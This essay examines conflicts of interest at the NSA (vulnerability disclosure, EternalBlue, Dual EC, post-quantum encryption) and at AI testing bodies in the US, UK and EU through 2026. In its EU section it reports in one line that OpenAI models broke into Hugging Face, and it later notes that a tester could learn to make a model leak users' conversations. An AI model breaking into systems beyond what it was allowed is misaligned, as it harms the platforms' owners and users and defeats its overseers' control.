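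Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, defended the merger in CyberScoop's *NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense*. He said that friends and adversaries now used "only one global network," so the NSA's offensive and defensive sides should each use what the other learned. The historian Matthew Aid replied that the defensive mission was "being demoted." Aid estimated that the SIGINT directorate was about twice the size of the Information Assurance Directorate, which had 3,000 people according to FCW's *NSA’s Information Assurance Directorate at a crossroads* (2016). Inglis accepted that a large component can overwhelm a small one, but thought the merger would make SIGINT managers answerable for defense as well.

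Richard George, the former technical director who had defended Dual EC, said technical staff on the two sides had always shared their methods. If so, the NSA did not need a merger to get the benefits Inglis described. George expected the difficulty to be how outsiders saw the change.

The merger lasted about three years. In October 2019 Rogers's successor, General Paul Nakasone, opened a Cybersecurity Directorate that again gave the protective mission its own leadership. A former defense official told Breaking Defense that this was "more a restoration of an older model than a transformational event." The new directorate still answers to the NSA's director, so Nakasone reversed the merger without adopting the review group's proposal.

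### How the government decides whether to disclose a flaw

The two missions conflict most sharply when the NSA finds a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to its maker. The government handles these cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which dates from 2010. The review group wanted nearly all such flaws repaired, with brief exceptions for urgent intelligence needs. According to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Obama made disclosure the default in January 2014.

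The exceptions were wider than the review group had wanted. In Lawfare's *Did President Obama Accept Recommendation 30?*, Jack Goldsmith, a former Justice Department official, examined what administration officials had told the *New York Times*. The policy they described covered "major" flaws, applied in "most" circumstances, and made exceptions for law enforcement as well as national security.

The White House published a charter for the process in November 2017. Under it, a case goes through these steps:

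1. An agency that learns of a flaw submits it, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it.
2. A secretariat run by the NSA notifies the other members, normally within one business day.
3. Members with a stake in the matter have five business days to agree or object. If any of them object, they try to settle the disagreement with the agency that submitted the flaw.
4. The Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if its members can't reach consensus. It weighs how widely people use the product, how much harm the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it, and how useful it is for intelligence or law enforcement.
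5. A member that disputes the decision can appeal through the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to disclose, an agency tells the maker, within seven business days where possible. If it is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders the case at least once a year.

The board includes members from the Departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, and from the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department. Most of these bodies are not intelligence agencies, which should help the case for disclosing flaws. But agreements with foreign partners or private sellers can keep some flaws out of the process, and outsiders can't check individual decisions.

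The NSA could also make an important decision before the board met. Curtis Dukes, then head of information assurance, told FCW (2016) that his directorate and the SIGINT side tried to agree on which flaws to disclose, and that Rogers, who was responsible for both missions, decided if they could not. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the remaining flaws were, or how long the agency had used the others before disclosing them.

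EternalBlue, an NSA tool for breaking into Windows computers, showed the harm that can result from keeping a software flaw secret. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the agency had used it for more than five years. After learning of a theft, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool. In May the WannaCry attack, which the United States later attributed to North Korea, used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals. In June the NotPetya attack, which Washington blamed on the Russian military, also used it and caused damage that a White House official later estimated at $10 billion.

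Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry, so disclosure doesn't protect people who fail to install updates. But earlier disclosure would have given them years to do so instead of two months. Unlike the flaw in Dual EC, this one was Microsoft's accident. The NSA wrongly assumed that it could keep its knowledge of the flaw to itself. It had been warned in August 2016, when the Shadow Brokers released tools that worked against Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet equipment. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* concluded that, under the government's own stated policy, the NSA almost certainly should have told those companies about the flaws.

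### Shared knowledge against divided loyalty

Supporters of the dual mission can point to cases where it worked well. In January 2020, three months after the new directorate opened, the NSA told Microsoft about a flaw that let attackers make malicious software look as if a trusted company had signed it. The NSA let Microsoft credit the agency publicly. People who break into computers for a living are well placed to find such flaws, and they know which defenses have kept them out.

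Clarke and colleagues thought that a separate agency could still get this knowledge by working closely with the NSA, but that may be too hopeful. Spies guard their methods most closely from outsiders, so a separate agency might never hear of the flaws it most needed to know about. Defenders inside the NSA at least have a chance to object, but their objections are worth less when the director can overrule them in private. A separate agency that did learn of a flaw could take its case directly to the White House.

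Whether a split would leave the defenders short of staff is harder to settle by reasoning alone. Brendan Conlon, who spent a decade in the NSA's network operations, told FCW that its skilled network defenders were also the people most likely to leave for better-paid private jobs. Two agencies would have to compete for them. General William Odom had made much the same argument in 1987, and NIST's shortage of specialists partly supported it. The review group's plan would have avoided such a shortage by moving the whole directorate. Inglis himself said that the defenders had too few people even inside the powerful NSA, and that their budget had not kept pace with the mission's importance because lawmakers found information assurance a "harder sell."

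The clearest advantage of separating the missions is credibility. Dukes said that companies struggled to tell the two missions apart and "tend to brand us as NSA." When FCW asked him about Dual EC, he would not discuss the specific claims but said the agency "does not intentionally weaken cryptographic standards." An official with no SIGINT colleagues to protect could have said more, and outsiders would have had more reason to believe the answer.

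But a new name and a separate budget would not have been enough. NIST was already a separate civilian agency when it approved Dual EC, and the proposed defense agency would have answered to the same cabinet secretary as the NSA. It would also have inherited narrower duties than critics sometimes assumed. Dukes explained in NSA's *In Discussion with Curt Dukes (IAD)* (2015) that a 1990 directive gave the NSA authority to secure systems that handle classified information or are critical to military and intelligence work. An independent agency with only that duty would have had little more obligation to protect the public than the old directorate did.

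### The dispute over post-quantum encryption

These arguments returned when governments began to prepare for quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, and an eavesdropper can record messages now and decrypt them later. In August 2015 the NSA advised suppliers that had not yet moved to elliptic curves to save their money and prepare for quantum-resistant methods instead. According to Kostyuk and Landau, it was unclear whether the agency was worried about quantum computers or about weaknesses in the existing methods.

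NIST's search led to a standard called ML-KEM in August 2024, which lets two computers agree on a secret key. Many companies use it alongside the older elliptic-curve method instead of replacing that method. This hybrid mixes a secret from each method, so an attacker has to break both. The NSA's rules for national security systems specify ML-KEM and do not require the older method. In 2025 a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the TLS protocol for secure web connections, adopted a draft for using ML-KEM alone.

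Bernstein led the opposition. He pointed out that new algorithms can fail suddenly. SIKE, another candidate in NIST's process, had survived years of study before researchers broke it in 2022, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Anyone who had used it in a hybrid still had the older protection, which adds little overhead. Bernstein also argued that the NSA was using the government's buying power to spread a weaker option, and he disputed the working group chairs' finding that there was enough agreement to adopt the draft.

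The NSA replies that it has confidence in ML-KEM. It argues that hybrids add complexity, which makes programming errors more likely, and would force users through another transition when they drop the older layer. Supporters of the draft at the IETF say that it is optional, that some users need it, and that the group is also standardizing hybrids. NIST also permits hybrids.

A back door would be much harder to hide in ML-KEM than it was in Dual EC. Academic researchers, most of them in Europe, designed ML-KEM for an open contest. It has no fixed points of unknown origin, because each user's software generates the corresponding numbers from a new random seed. The NSA could still know of a mathematical attack that public researchers have missed, but its plan to protect American secrets with ML-KEM makes this less likely, since foreign mathematicians might find the same attack. The NSA also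 used Dual EC in its own equipment, but that was less reassuring because only someone with a secret number could use the back door.

The older layer can still be useful, because an honestly designed algorithm can fail. The security agencies of Germany and France, which do not gather signals intelligence, recommend hybrids. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the country's signals intelligence agency, accepts them as a temporary step but would prefer to use post-quantum encryption alone eventually. We might expect this pattern if a dual mission influenced an agency's advice, but four countries are too few to show that it does, and there are reasonable technical arguments for either choice.

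Bernstein's complaints did not reverse the adoption of the draft. In November 2025 the working group called for final comments, and he and other critics objected again. The IETF had not published the draft as a standard by the end of that year.

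## Whether AI bodies should both promote and police AI, 2023 to 2026

Public bodies that oversee AI can face two conflicts of interest. One is the NSA's conflict between protecting systems and exploiting them. The other arises when the same body must both promote a technology and regulate or test it.

The two conflicts lead to different failures. An intelligence agency has a reason to keep quiet about flaws, while a body that promotes a technology has a reason to set weak rules or play down bad results, because strict rules could slow the industry. Publishing test results is a good check on a promoter, but an intelligence agency that published every flaw it found would lose the ones it wanted to exploit.

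Writers on AI governance seldom seem to draw on the NSA's history. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) is among the papers that come closest, and it objects to the power that the NSA's director now has over AI testing. Comparisons with nuclear energy are more common and mostly concern the second conflict.

### Two nuclear precedents

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private American companies. It required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also made the country's nuclear weapons, to both encourage the new industry and license its reactors. In 1961 the AEC gave its regulatory staff a separate director, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both promotion and regulation.

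Critics had good evidence that promotion affected the AEC's judgment. In the mid-1960s its experts updated an earlier study of reactor accidents and found that the worst case could kill about 45,000 people, up from 3,400. The AEC did not release the update until 1973. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own researchers said they doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as its rules assumed.

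Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, giving licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and development to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. But most of the regulatory staff moved to the NRC, and after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced their work. A regulator with no other duties can also neglect the benefits of what it regulates. Congress evidently thought the NRC had done so, because in 2024 it told the commission to revise its mission statement to include avoiding unnecessary limits on nuclear energy.

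The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has kept both roles. Under its statute, it must promote the peaceful use of atomic energy and ensure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. In May 2023, Sam Altman and two other OpenAI leaders wrote that the most advanced AI projects would eventually need something like the IAEA, with powers to inspect systems and test whether they met safety standards.

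The IAEA's two roles support each other better than the AEC's did. Countries accept its inspectors partly because they get help with nuclear medicine, farming and power in return. The inspectors check whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons, while national regulators decide whether a reactor is safe enough to run, so the agency can promote reactors without having to license them. Its best-known failure was missing Iraq's secret weapons program before the 1991 Gulf War, mainly because inspectors mostly visited sites Iraq had declared. An AI agency that checked for secret military projects might work similarly, but one that decided whether a company could release a profitable model would be more like the AEC.

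### Research on regulators with competing duties

A more recent case is the US Minerals Management Service, which leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's royalties and regulated the safety of offshore drilling. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started a vast oil spill. The Obama administration blamed the agency's conflicting missions and split it into three bodies.

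Christopher Carrigan, a scholar of regulation, examined this explanation in *Structured to Fail?* (2017). He found some support for it in the White House budget office's ratings of federal programs under President George W. Bush, in which regulators with other duties scored worse on average than those that only regulated. The explanation fitted the offshore case less well, because the staff who collected royalties had worked largely apart from those who oversaw drilling. The pursuit of revenue was therefore an unlikely cause of weak safety rules. Carrigan put more weight on politics. Presidents, Congress and much of the public had wanted more offshore oil, and the agency had gone along with them.

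A split would not have changed those wishes, and it can make it harder to coordinate related decisions, such as where companies may drill and what precautions they must take. The ratings also cannot show that dividing an agency improves it, because governments may give several duties to the agencies with the hardest problems, which would lower their scores whatever their structure.

Congress has other ways to protect a neglected duty. In *Public Agencies as Lobbyists* (2005), J. R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman studied the federal commission that licenses hydroelectric dams, which had long put power generation ahead of wildlife. The commission paid more attention to wildlife after Congress gave environmental agencies a stronger say in its licenses. An outside body with a right to object can apparently correct an agency that neglects one of its duties, but the outside body needs its own experts,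 which NIST lacked when it dealt with the NSA.

### Three AI bodies

The United States, Britain and the European Union have each set up a body to test advanced AI, with different powers and different duties to industry.

| | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it promotes | American AI companies and standards | Little directly, but its ministry promotes British AI | AI research and use in Europe |
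| What it can compel | Nothing | Nothing | Documents, access to models, corrections and withdrawal from the market |
| Who controls its budget | Congress and the Commerce Department | The science ministry and the Treasury | The European Commission, within a budget that Parliament and member states approve |
| Whether it publishes findings | It did until officials stopped it in 2026 | Often, but by choice | It has no general duty to publish evaluations |

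The American center has the most explicit duty to promote AI. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaunched it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would be the industry's main contact in the government. It would test AI for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and look for back doors in foreign systems. It would also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries.

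CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The Commerce Department later removed the details from its website, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models, Gizmodo reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

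National security secrecy may explain the pause better than CAISI's duty to promote AI, which doesn't fit the evidence well. Senator Ted Budd pointed out in *CAISI Letter* (2026) that the center had used its public reports to compare Chinese models with American ones and to expose security flaws in the Chinese models. American companies benefit from such reports. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained in August that CAISI was refusing to publish findings about content manipulation by Chinese AI. OpenAI wanted the government to give the center more money and support. The *Journal* linked the pause to fears that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

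The center has also become less independent. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader, and NIST's director was also running it. Two former officials said that its staff were now supposed to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money. CAISI received $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Its name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence because President Donald Trump had ordered the executive branch to stop using the term "artificial intelligence."

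In Britain the conflict lies mainly in the department that houses the AI Security Institute. The institute is a research directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the AI industry. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented help for British AI firms and protection from AI threats as a single package. The institute also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers whose systems governments want to test.

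The institute still publishes results that developers may not welcome, including a large study of how AI models persuade people. It also found that the best freely available models were only four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in hacking ability, a narrower gap than it had measured for most of 2025. That finding weakens the case for controlling dangerous abilities by restricting a few companies' models. But CAISI also published its findings until officials told it to stop, and British ministers could presumably give the institute the same order. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Companies may share less with the institute if they expect it to become their regulator.

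When the European Commission's AI Office opened in 2024, it had units for AI research and innovation alongside units for safety and compliance. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and have a model taken off the market, as Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. It can also fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

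The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October it faced the first test of the rules, over incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Four months are too few to tell whether the office's promotional work has softened its enforcement. A staff shortage may be the more immediate problem, since the office's evaluation unit had 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Having legal powers also doesn't ensure that a regulator learns when to use them. In July, shortly before the powers took effect, OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the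 AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

### The NSA as a tester and user of AI

AI models that find software flaws renew the conflict between the NSA's two missions. In September 2023 the agency announced an AI Security Center within its cybersecurity directorate, to protect American AI from theft and tampering and to help national security agencies adopt it safely. The center belongs to the COMSEC side, but the NSA's role in AI has since grown well beyond it.

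Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which AI models are "covered frontier models," based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers can volunteer such a model for up to 30 days of government testing before they release it to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. The agencies running the program only have to consult NIST, roughly the reverse of what Congress intended in the Computer Security Act of 1987. The order is narrower than the Act because it concerns only hacking ability and rules out mandatory licensing.

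The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. Outsiders also could not examine the rules for the voluntary tests, which the administration finalized in August but had not released by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In the fall, the White House's cyber office refused to give a nonprofit key documents despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system.

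The NSA also wants to use these models. In a June 5 memorandum, the president told national security agencies to make the most advanced ones broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits on it (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). In August, the agency's deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

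In a joint exercise with Anthropic, intelligence agencies had already seen Mythos find flaws in highly secure government systems within hours, an official told Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Senator Mark Warner, citing the NSA's director, said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems," but the official said that finding the flaws so quickly did not mean Mythos could have exploited them in that time.

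Such tests help defenders, who can repair flaws before an enemy finds them. But a model that finds flaws in American systems can also find them in foreign ones, which often run the same software. The models could also become targets. If an NSA tester learned how to make a widely used model leak its users' conversations, the agency would again have to choose between telling the developer and keeping the method for itself.

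There is no public evidence that the NSA has misused its access in this way. The order calls for limits on how agencies use the models they test, and it sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. But because the testing rules are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA is allowed to keep a flaw secret if it finds one during a test.

### Keeping the roles together

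The best argument for giving the NSA a large part in testing is its expertise. Few people can judge how well a model hacks, and many of them work for intelligence agencies or AI companies. A new testing body without such people would have to take someone else's word for the results, as NIST did with Dual EC. CAISI has tried to share the expertise instead. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a testing task force that CAISI leads and that includes the NSA and several civilian departments.

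Supporters of CAISI's ties to industry argue instead that companies may show a friendly body more than they would show a regulator that could fine them. Budd credits the center's partnerships with making its experts a trusted resource for American developers. Such access is a good reason for a tester to cooperate with companies, but a weaker reason to give it the job of opposing foreign regulation on their behalf. The British institute also works closely with developers, and its mission does not include opposing foreign regulation.

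Voluntary cooperation can also break down. The Congressional Research Service warns that the new testing program will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. But other developers may now hesitate to decline because of what happened to Anthropic. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration told the company to keep foreign nationals from using its latest models. Anthropic then disabled the models for every customer, the Associated Press reported.

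The Federation of American Scientists proposes two safeguards that would leave the NSA in its role. NIST would publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get early access to models. Federally funded research centers would assess the evaluation standards, and government agencies would keep the final decision. The research centers already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money, but they are less independent of the government. One candidate, a center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, has long worked for the NSA. The center could catch technical mistakes, but it might be reluctant to accuse its sponsor of hiding a flaw.

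Congress could remedy CAISI's problem more directly by requiring the center to publish its findings, except for details that would help an attacker, and by having someone outside the NSA and the White House review what it withheld. Budd instead asked the White House to let the center publish again, but officials who granted that request could later reverse it.
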